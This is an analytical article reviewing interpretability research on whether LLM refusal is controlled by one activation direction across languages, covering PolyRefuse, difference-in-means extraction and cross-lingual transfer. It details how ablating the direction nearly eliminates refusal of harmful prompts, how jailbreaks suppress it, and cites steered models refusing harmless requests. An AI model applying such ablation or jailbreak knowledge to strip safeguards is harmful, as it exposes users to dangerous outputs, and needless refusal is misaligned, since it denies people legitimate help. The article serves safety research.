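# Is refusal one direction in every language? Limits of the single-direction account in multilingual models

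## What it means to say that one direction controls refusal

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it, typically with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Developers train this behaviour mainly during fine-tuning, when a model that has already learned to predict text learns to follow instructions and to turn down harmful ones. A model trained this way will sometimes decline a request in English but answer the same request in Korean or Yoruba.

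Since 2024, much of the research on refusal has started from the idea that a single direction in a model's internal activations switches refusal on and off. Researchers first showed this in English, as *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, points out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) then tested the idea in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* and called the direction universal. "Universal" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. Telling them apart requires knowing what a direction is and what researchers do to a model when they test one.

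### The residual stream and concepts as directions

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer in turn computes something from a linear projection of the vector and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

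No single coordinate of the residual stream has a special meaning, because rotating the whole space, together with the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have reason to look for concepts as directions, which may involve all the coordinates.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts do lie along such directions. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a recent formal version. At a fixed layer, the activation of token $t$ in prompt $x$ is approximately

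$$h_t(x) = b + \sum_j \alpha_{j,t}(x)\, v_j$$

Here each $v_j$ is a unit vector for some concept, nearly perpendicular to the others. $\alpha_{j,t}(x)$ is the amount of that concept in the activation, and $b$ is an offset that is the same for every prompt. We measure a concept by projecting the activation onto its direction, $\hat\alpha = (h - b)^\top v$. We intervene on it by replacing the measured amount with a chosen amount $\alpha'$, which gives $h' = h + (\alpha' - \hat\alpha)\,v$.

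Not every concept corresponds to a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which sentiment, or the latitude and longitude of places, lies along a line, and others in which the days of the week lie on a circle. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how it is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, feature and set of test inputs. On that view, a claim about every language applies to a very wide set of test inputs, and evidence from English prompts covers only a small part of it.

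### Extracting, removing and adding a direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position near the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

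Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and two harmful prompts gave the activations $(4, 7)$ and $(6, 5)$, while two harmless ones gave $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$. The averages are $(5, 6)$ and $(2, 2)$, so their difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

Ablation removes from an activation its component along that direction:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

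For the harmful activation $(4, 7)$, the component along $\hat r$ is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 7 = 8$. Subtracting $8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4)$ leaves $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$. This is the intervention formula above with $b$ and $\alpha'$ both set to zero. The choice to set $b$ to zero matters because the harmless prompts in the example have an average component of 2.8 along $\hat r$, so ablation pushes a harmful prompt's activation well past the harmless average, to a place where neither kind of prompt normally lies.

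Addition puts in a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the harmless activation $(3, 1)$ becomes $(6, 5)$, and its component along $\hat r$ rises from 2.6 to 7.6. The result equals one of the harmful activations in this example, but in a real model it would only be near them, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in many other ways.

Researchers ablate the direction at every layer and every token position, because otherwise a later layer could add the component back. Adding the direction at a single layer is enough, since whatever enters the residual stream tends to stay there.

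### The English experiments of 2024

The single-direction account comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To extract the refusal directions, they used harmful instructions from the AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023 datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests.

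*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, explains how the group arrived at this idea. They first tried to find the circuit for refusal, the specific neurons and attention heads that produce it, but found only a rough outline. They then looked for a more abstract explanation and guessed that many different harmful prompts produce the same intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them.

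Both predictions held. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covered ten categories, including fraud and physical harm. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained one of a list of stock phrases. Ablating the direction lowered the refusal score of Llama-3 8B from 0.95 to 0.01. The preview tested addition on 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for five books about machine learning, Gemma 7B replied that supplying such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

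This is good causal evidence, and the effect of ablation is about as large as it could be, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction represents. The two sets of prompts differ in harmfulness, and the models refuse nearly all of one set and almost none of the other, so the average difference between the sets mixes harmfulness with refusal. The same problem affects a plot in the preview, where harmful and harmless activations separate along a single axis. The group took the plot as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but it would look the same if the axis tracked harmfulness and the model computed refusal from it elsewhere. An appendix to the published paper adds a further hint, reporting that the direction is already present in the base models, before the fine-tuning that teaches them to refuse. Presumably fine-tuning attached refusal to something that was already there.

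The direction found by difference in means also affects behavior other than refusal. Ablating it leaves general benchmark scores mostly unchanged but lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 52.8 to 48.7 for Llama-3 8B and from 61.1 to 52.8 for Gemma 2 9B.

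The group acknowledged most of this. The preview makes no claim about what the directions represent, and allows that they may stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person could interpret. The group did not know how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. They thought a better method might extract a cleaner direction, and were unsure whether the result would hold in larger models with different fine-tuning. One of the project's supervisors later commented under the post that, even at the time, he had regarded it as standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions. Researchers who expect this may be slow to look for a second direction.

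### Five claims in one phrase

The 2024 work varied the model and kept the language fixed. Once the language varies too, the phrase "one universal direction" runs together at least five claims:

1. Harmful and harmless prompts separate along the same direction in every language.
2. The directions that researchers extract from different languages are parallel, or nearly so.
3. Ablating the direction of one language (the source language) lowers refusal in others (the target languages).
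4. Adding the direction of the source language raises refusal of harmful prompts in the target languages, without making the model refuse harmless ones.
5. Nothing else controls refusal.

Claim 1 is about classification. To test it, one projects activations onto the direction and checks whether the two kinds of prompt fall on different sides. Claim 2 is about geometry and is usually tested with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Neither test changes the model's activations, and neither shows what the model does with the direction. Lee and colleagues make this distinction in general terms, calling the formation of a representation (one can recover the feature from the activations) logically distinct from its use (later computation depends on it).

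Claims 3 and 4 are about use. Claim 4 sets a stricter standard than the 2024 addition experiment, which counted refusal of harmless prompts as success. A direction that made a model refuse every request in Thai would raise refusal of harmful Thai prompts to 100%, but we would learn very little from it about how the model distinguishes requests it should refuse from the rest. The second half of claim 4 is there to exclude such a direction.

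Wang and colleagues use universality to mean that directions from different languages are roughly interchangeable. They support this with cosines, ablations and additions scored on harmful prompts, none of which were designed to test claim 5. But readers are likely to infer claim 5 from the words "single" and "universal", and it is the claim that matters most to anyone hoping to monitor or repair refusal in all languages by watching one number.

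### Why the first four claims leave the fifth open

Suppose a model refuses exactly when two numbers in its residual stream, $u$ and $w$, satisfy $u > 5$ and $w > 3$. Let $u$ track harmfulness, and let $w$ track something all the test prompts share, such as being a request addressed to the assistant. In every language, clearly harmful prompts have $(u, w) = (8, 4)$, harmless ones have $(2, 4)$, and a few awkwardly worded harmful prompts have $(4, 4)$, so the model wrongly answers them.

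Now run the tests:

- The two kinds of prompt separate along $u$ in every language, as claim 1 requires.
- The difference in means between clearly harmful and harmless prompts is $(6, 0)$ in every language, so the directions are perfectly parallel and claim 2 holds.
- Ablating that direction sets $u$ to 0, and the model stops refusing in every language (claim 3).
- Adding 3 to $u$ lifts the awkward prompts to 7, and the model refuses them. Harmless prompts rise only to 5, which is not above the threshold, so the model still answers them (claim 4).

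All four claims are true, but the fifth is false because setting $w$ to 0 would also end every refusal. The tests could not have revealed this, because difference in means cancels whatever the harmful and harmless prompts have in common, including $w$, and none of the interventions changed $w$. Success with one direction shows that it matters on the prompts tested, but not whether other directions matter too. If $w$ were 2 in one language, the model would never refuse in that language, no matter how parallel the directions were.

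Real models show similar gaps. The preview cites earlier work by Zou and colleagues (2023) on Vicuna 13B. When the researchers appended jailbreak text to prompts, a harmfulness direction still classified the prompts accurately, but the refusal rate fell, so the direction no longer predicted what the model did. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals directly, without reversing the model's assessment of the request. Their summary adds that a model may internally class an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

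In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the two directions are almost perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them (an angle of about 81 degrees), even though harmful and harmless prompts separate cleanly along the harmfulness direction, with averages about five standard deviations apart. For such a model, showing that claim 1 holds in a hundred languages would provide almost no evidence about refusal.

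These results distinguish claim 1 from the claims about control. Other results so far count against claim 5, at least in its strict form. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on safety, lack of ability and lack of information. The directions differed, and several components of refusal remained after ablation. Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of directions, which they call refusal cones, in which every direction affects refusal. Some of the models they studied are closely related to those in which one direction had seemed to be enough.

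## The evidence for a direction shared across languages

Even if refusal involves several directions, the most influential one could still be the same in every language. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. The weaker version, which they call English-centric, is that a refusal direction extracted from English also works in other languages. The stronger version, which they call universal, is that a direction extracted from any language the model can handle works about as well as one from any other.

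Researchers had some reason to expect at least the weaker version. Speakers of every language refuse requests, and earlier research had found that models trained mostly on English often use English as an intermediate step when processing other languages. But such a model might satisfy only the weaker version. The English direction could work on Thai prompts because the model partly converts them to English internally, while a direction extracted from Thai prompts might mostly capture features the model uses only for Thai. Testing the stronger version requires extracting directions from several languages and trying each on the others.

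### The PolyRefuse dataset

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. They used Google Translate to translate English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. Together with English, these languages cover seven language families and seven writing systems. The harmful prompts come from the same three English collections that Arditi and colleagues used, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts.

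Every prompt has a counterpart in every other language, so a model cannot appear safer in Dutch than in Korean merely because the Dutch prompts were about milder topics. Translation errors could still affect the comparison, so the group translated the harmful test prompts back into English and measured how close in meaning they were to the originals. Dutch scored 91 out of 100, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72, the lowest of the 11 languages with a reported score. The group regards 72 as good enough, but some of the harmful Yoruba prompts may well be garbled.

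WildGuard, an open classifier, labeled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Non-English prompts and answers were translated into English before classification.

### Which languages count as safety-aligned

Before any intervention, three chat models answered the following percentages of the harmful prompts:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
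| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

How many harmful prompts get answered depends a great deal on the model. Gemma-2-9B answers fewer in Korean than Qwen2.5-7B does in English. But all three models answer most of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, and none does in any other language.

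In a footnote, Wang and colleagues define a language as safety-aligned if the model shows "stable and robust refusal responses" in it, but they give no numerical cut-off. They highlight compliance rates above 10% in their table, and Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, treats 10% as the cut-off. Wang and colleagues cannot have applied that cut-off, because they chose German, Chinese and Thai as source languages partly for being safety-aligned, and all three are among the ten of 14 languages that exceed 10% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the appendix, they also count Korean as safety-aligned, although Llama-3.1-8B answers 29% of the harmful Korean prompts.

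In practice, "safety-aligned" describes every language in the study except Yoruba. The definition is loose, but this has little effect on the results because any cut-off between 30% and 56% would give the same grouping. In the title, "safety-aligned" therefore means that a given model already refuses most harmful prompts in that language, though it may still answer a quarter of them.

### Ablating one language's direction in another

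Wang and colleagues first ablated the English direction in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and gave them the harmful test prompts in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, including in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had refused well in many languages. Compliance also rose in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B went from answering 57% of the harmful prompts to answering 87%, so ablation removed about 70% of its refusals.

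The second experiment used directions from German, Chinese and Thai, which have different scripts and belong to different language families. Ablating any one of these directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B brought compliance in the safety-aligned languages close to or above 90%. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance exceeded 90% even in Yoruba.

An appendix adds four more source languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well to most of the other languages, but the Yoruba direction mostly failed. It transferred somewhat better in Gemma-2-9B, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. In total, eight of the 14 languages served as sources, and seven yielded a direction that transferred widely.

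This is strong evidence for claim 3, that ablating a source language's direction lowers refusal in target languages. The Gemma results are the most convincing because, before ablation, the model answered fewer than 8% of the harmful prompts in every language except Yoruba, and a rise to about 90% is far too large to be noise. If a direction extracted from German prompts stops refusals in Korean, it cannot consist only of features that the model uses for German.

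Other researchers have found much the same. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and extracted one direction from the pooled activations of ten high-resource languages. Ablating it at middle layers lowered refusal of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B, and to below 15% in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The pooled direction worked better than the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and about equally well in Llama. We would expect this if a shared component controls refusal, since pooling averages out some of what is peculiar to each language. (A larger sample of activations may also have helped.)

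Some evidence also comes from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) computed refusal steering vectors from prompts in English or Chinese and applied them to prompts in the other language. It also describes an intermediate phase of the model's processing that appears not to depend on the input language, which fits the transfer results. However, this is an easy case for transfer because English and Chinese make up most of LLaDA's non-code training text.

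A model that complies after ablation does not always produce harmful content. In one published example, the group asked Gemma-2-9B in Korean for a social media campaign to shame overweight people. The ablated model did not refuse, but it wrote a campaign that encouraged a positive body image. The group calls such cases shallow jailbreaks and reports that they make up a relatively small fraction of the compliant answers.

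The second concerns the English-centric and universal hypotheses, which are harder to tell apart than they seem. If a model converts Thai prompts into an English-like form before it assesses them, the direction extracted from Thai prompts may be the English direction. It would then transfer to every other language, and the experiment would support the universal hypothesis even though English had a special role in the model. The results show that the languages share a direction but don't establish where it comes from.

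The third matters more to whether the shared direction represents refusal. Suppose a model detects harm the same way in all languages, then uses 14 separate mechanisms, one per language, to turn that detection into a refusal. Ablating the shared harmfulness direction would disable all 14 at once. The results would look just like those above, even though only the detection of harm would be shared across languages.

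### Adding the direction to harmful prompts

In the opposite experiment, Wang and colleagues added directions from English, German and Thai at a single layer while the models processed harmful prompts. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception, as the models still complied more often there whichever language the direction came from. Ivanova later found a similar partial effect in two other languages where the model seldom refuses.

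These results support the first half of claim 4, that addition raises refusal of harmful prompts in the target languages. The study does not test the second half, that the model still answers harmless prompts. The group had the data to test it, because the version of PolyRefuse that Wang and colleagues released includes harmless test prompts in all 14 languages.

The omission matters because there is good reason to expect the models to fail such a test. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding the English direction makes models refuse harmless English requests. If the directions of different languages are interchangeable, adding the German direction should also make a model refuse harmless requests in Thai. Claim 4 would hold only if adding some amount of the direction made the model refuse harmful prompts without making it refuse harmless ones. Such an amount may exist for some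 languages and not for others.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, applied an English refusal direction to prompts in five African languages and Arabic. In Llama-3-8B, refusal of harmful Yoruba prompts rose from 14% to 95%, but the model also refused every harmless prompt. Mistral-7B refused only 8% of the harmless Yoruba prompts, but its refusal of harmful ones rose by only 25 percentage points. In Arabic the method mostly backfired, and Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer harmful prompts than before.

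These figures are weak evidence about PolyRefuse. Faruna's method raises the component along the direction to a minimum value wherever it is lower, rather than adding a fixed amount. A harmful and a harmless prompt that both start below the minimum therefore end up with the same component, which removes the difference the model would need to treat them differently. Many apparent refusals in the smaller models were only statements that the model was unsure of the language. Faruna also reports that Qwen2.5-7B refuses 11% of harmful Arabic prompts at baseline, where Wang and colleagues found about 84%, so the two studies must differ considerably in their prompts, scoring or settings.

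### Why models still answer harmful prompts in some languages

The refusal directions that Wang and colleagues extracted from different languages are approximately parallel, which would explain why one can replace another. Yet Llama-3.1-8B answers 29% of harmful prompts in Korean and only 2% in English. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two kinds form distinct clusters in English but overlap more in other languages, and the harmful prompts that a model answers lie between the clusters. On this view, a Korean prompt and its English original lie on the same axis, but the Korean one may be too close to the harmless prompts to trigger a refusal. The group therefore recommends that developers work on separating the two kinds of prompt more cleanly.

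The parallel directions are evidence for claim 2. The overlap weakens the case for claim 1, since harmful and harmless prompts may differ along the same axis in every language without separating well in all of them.

Overlap between harmful and harmless prompts does not easily explain why safety fails in Yoruba, the language whose failures most need explaining. By the group's own clustering score, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B separate harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet they answer most harmful prompts in Yoruba and few in German. Aziz and colleagues also call the explanation incomplete, because models often answer harmful prompts in low-resource languages even when the harmfulness is still detectable in the activations. The overlap may therefore account for some failures, perhaps including the Korean ones, but something else must cause those in Yoruba.

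Another result in the study bears on claim 5, that nothing besides the refusal direction controls refusal. Wang and colleagues computed a second vector, the average activation on harmful prompts that a model answered minus the average on harmful prompts that it refused. Adding this vector made the models answer many prompts they had refused, and subtracting it made them refuse most of those they had answered. Claim 5 is therefore false unless the second vector works only through its component along the refusal direction.

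### Safety alignment and resource level

Wang and colleagues restrict the claim in their title to safety-aligned languages, but in the text they add that transfer does not appear to depend on a language's structure, script or resource level. The evidence on structure and script is good, since the directions transfer between languages as different as German, Korean and Thai.

There is much less evidence on resource level. A footnote gives Polish, Thai and Yoruba as examples of mid- and low-resource languages. Ivanova points out that Yoruba is the only one of the 14 that is clearly low-resource. On a common 0-to-5 scale of resources for language technology, Polish is in class 4, Thai in class 3 and Yoruba in class 2.

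The conclusion about resource level therefore depends on Yoruba alone, and the Yoruba results are mixed. Ablating other languages' directions does raise compliance in Yoruba, which fits the claim fairly well, but ablating the Yoruba direction mostly fails to raise compliance in other languages. Yoruba is also the only language in the study that is not safety-aligned, so this failure could be due to a lack of Yoruba training text or to the rarity of refusals in Yoruba. The second explanation is plausible because each direction was extracted only from harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing, and there are few such prompts in a language with few refusals.

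Wang and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of limitations. They studied only 14 languages, and they note that transfer may depend on how much text in each language the model saw during pretraining. They also warn that the findings may not extend to languages with extremely limited data. That warning is hard to reconcile with the statement that resource level does not matter, and it fits the Yoruba results better.

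## Extracting a direction and comparing it between languages

The Yoruba direction may have failed to transfer because of how researchers extracted it. To compute a difference in means, researchers choose which prompts to contrast, which token and layer to read activations from, which prompts to discard, and which of the resulting vectors to keep. Several of these choices can make directions from different languages look more alike than refusal in those languages is.

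### Which prompts to contrast

Researchers usually contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones, but they can also contrast refused prompts with answered ones. The two contrasts give different vectors only because models mistakenly answer some harmful prompts and refuse some harmless ones.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose each activation is the sum of a common base, a vector $H$ if the prompt is harmful, and a vector $R$ if the model refuses it. If the model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful prompts and $q$ of the harmless ones, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is

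$$H + (p - q)\,R$$

Llama-3.1-8B refuses about 98% of harmful prompts in English and 17% in Yoruba. If it refuses no harmless prompts, the formula gives $H + 0.98R$ for English and $H + 0.17R$ for Yoruba. The English vector mixes harmfulness and refusal almost equally, while the Yoruba vector is mostly harmfulness.

To isolate $R$, one can compare refused harmful prompts with answered ones. Wang and colleagues' second vector is this contrast with its sign reversed. Adding it made Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answer 20% to 38% of the harmful prompts they had refused, depending on the language. The contrast may still not isolate $R$, because the prompts a model answers may also be less clearly harmful.

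*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) built a harmful-minus-harmless vector and a refused-minus-answered vector for the multilingual model Sarvam-30B and found them nearly perpendicular.

### Which token to read

A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. Arditi et al. and Wang et al. both took their candidate directions from the template tokens that follow the request, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply.

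The token at which activations are measured may matter. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt left out the template tokens after the instruction. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

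Their first experiment used plain requests without jailbreak text, sorted into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones served as two reference clusters. The group then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

| | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
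| Harmful but answered | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the answered cluster |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to the harmless cluster | Closer to the refused cluster |

At the end of the instruction, activations cluster by harmfulness, and at the end of the prompt they cluster by what the model does next. The group also tested the other template tokens and the three tokens before them. The last token of the instruction was the only one where activations clustered by harmfulness in all the models.

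Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the objection that both positions might encode harmfulness, with the model misclassifying some requests by the end of the prompt. It would then answer the harmful requests it had misclassified as harmless, and the activations would appear to cluster by behavior.

To settle this, the group intervened with its harmfulness and refusal directions, one from each position. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the refusal rate alone which of the two directions they have found.

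To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the group appended a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answers "Certainly", but either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

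This is good evidence that the two directions differ, because adding them to the same harmless request pushes the answer in opposite ways. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. In the online discussion of the work, one of the researchers told a reader that "refusal rate" in this task meant the share of "No" answers. But "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. If the refusal direction makes negative words more likely in general, a model could come to assess the cake request as harmful and still answer "No". The researcher accepted that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting words the model has learned to use in refusals.

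Other results from the group support the separation. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the request still registered as harmful, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A classifier built on that signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, but it describes jailbreaks as suppressing both and proposes fine-tuning models to couple the two directions.

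In multilingual work, a single extraction can pick up either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction, and it is hard to tell which one was found because ablating either may lower refusal. Wang and colleagues extract from template tokens, which suggests that they found mostly refusal, and they describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm. However, Llama-3.1-8B has five template tokens after the instruction, and they report that the first and the last work best. The first comes directly after the token where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, so a direction extracted there may be a mixture. The labels that papers use don't resolve this, since Aziz and colleagues contrast the same kinds of prompt at the final token and call the result a harmfulness direction.

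### Which layer to read

Some researchers choose the layers in advance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts directions at about 36%, 62.5% and 75% of a model's depth. This prevents them from picking a layer because it gives the result they want, but the chosen layers may not be the ones that matter for refusal.

Others choose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts separate best. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) does this and attributes the rule to Arditi and colleagues. Ablating the resulting direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%, a much smaller effect than the near-total loss of refusal in the 2024 experiments. The choice of layer may not explain the difference, since the studies used different setups. However, prompts can separate well at a layer that doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

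*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* selects the layer and token whose direction changes refusal most. Wang and colleagues use the same method, as do Aziz and colleagues, who chose layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues found the strongest similarity between languages at about the same depths.

### Discarding prompts and picking the winner

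To find the harmful prompts that a model leaned towards refusing, Wang and colleagues identified the tokens that typically begin a refusal in each language, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German, and added up the probability $P$ that the model would begin its reply with one of them. The refusal score is the log-odds of that probability:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log P - \log(1 - P)$$

A score of zero means that a refusal token is as likely as not. The group discarded every harmful prompt with a negative score, which would include a prompt with a 20% chance of a refusal token, since $\log(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.4$. The group then sampled 128 of the remaining harmful prompts per language for extraction, together with 128 harmless ones.

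In the simple model above, this step sets $p$ to 1 in every language. The English and Yoruba vectors, which were $H + 0.98R$ and $H + 0.17R$, both become $H + R$, so their directions are identical even though the model still refuses about six times as often in English.

The step is reasonable if the aim is to study what happens when a model refuses. But the Korean direction is then computed only from Korean prompts on which refusal works. Those may well be the prompts that the model processes most like English ones, and discarding the others would then make the two languages look more alike.

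The last choice is which candidate direction to use. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and five suitable token positions, which gives 160 candidates per language. Arditi and colleagues ablated each candidate on a small validation set and kept the one that lowered the refusal score most. They considered only candidates that made the model likely to refuse harmless prompts when added and barely changed its predictions on those prompts when ablated. Wang and colleagues excluded candidates whose ablation changed the first token's probabilities too much, then kept the one that reduced refusal most.

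The choice of candidate matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the chosen English direction lowered refusal from 99% to 2% and left scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues also tried two other candidates. Ablating one from layer 3 left refusal at 55%, and ablating one from layer 12 left it at 100%, even though the chosen direction came from about the same layer. Ablating either one also lowered benchmark scores. So even in one language and with one method, ablating the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts may have no effect on refusal if researchers measure that difference at the wrong token.

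This procedure looks for a direction that works, so if even one of the 160 candidates nearly eliminates refusal, the researchers will find it and report it as the refusal direction. The other 159 may affect refusal partly, differently or not at all, but reporting a single direction leaves them out. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their procedure heuristic and their paper an existence proof.

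Selection is less of a problem for the transfer results. The English direction was chosen without any Korean prompts, so its success in Korean is a fair test. The test prompts were also separate from the validation prompts, which guards against picking a direction that scored well in validation by chance. Claim 3 therefore still stands, but the procedure cannot support claim 5 because it stops once it has found one direction that works.

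### When few refusals are left to average

The procedure always produces a winner, even in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. In Aziz and colleagues' version of PolyRefuse, each language has 260 harmful prompts for extraction and 39 for validation. If we apply the refusal rates from the test prompts to sets of that size, roughly this many would survive the discarding step:

| Model and language | Refusal rate | Left for extraction | Left for validation |
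|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Yoruba | 43% | 113 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba | 26% | 68 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba | 17% | 44 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Bashkir | 12% | 31 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Tajik | 8% | 21 | 3 |

The last two rows use refusal rates from Ivanova's replication in two languages with even fewer resources than Yoruba. These are only estimates, because the discarding step uses the first token of a reply, while the refusal rates come from a classifier that uses the whole reply. But no row reaches the 128 prompts that Wang and colleagues sampled, and Gemma, which comes closest, is also the model in which the Yoruba direction transferred best.

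Having few prompts makes the average noisier, though perhaps less than one would expect. Let $D$ be the true distance between the two averages and $L$ the typical distance of a prompt from its own group's average. With $n_1$ harmful and $n_2$ harmless prompts, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{L}{D}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

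If $L$ is twice $D$, 128 prompts of each kind give a cosine of 0.97, and reducing the harmful prompts to 21 still gives 0.90. Unless the two groups overlap far more than this, a small sample cannot explain why a direction fails completely.

The kind of prompt that passes the filter may matter more. Wang and colleagues list "I" as Llama-3.1-8B's refusal token in Yoruba, which suggests that the model often declines Yoruba requests in English. Faruna's smaller models often gave replies like "I am not sure what language this is". Such a reply would also pass the filter because it starts with "I". If these replies are common, the average reflects confusion as well as refusal.

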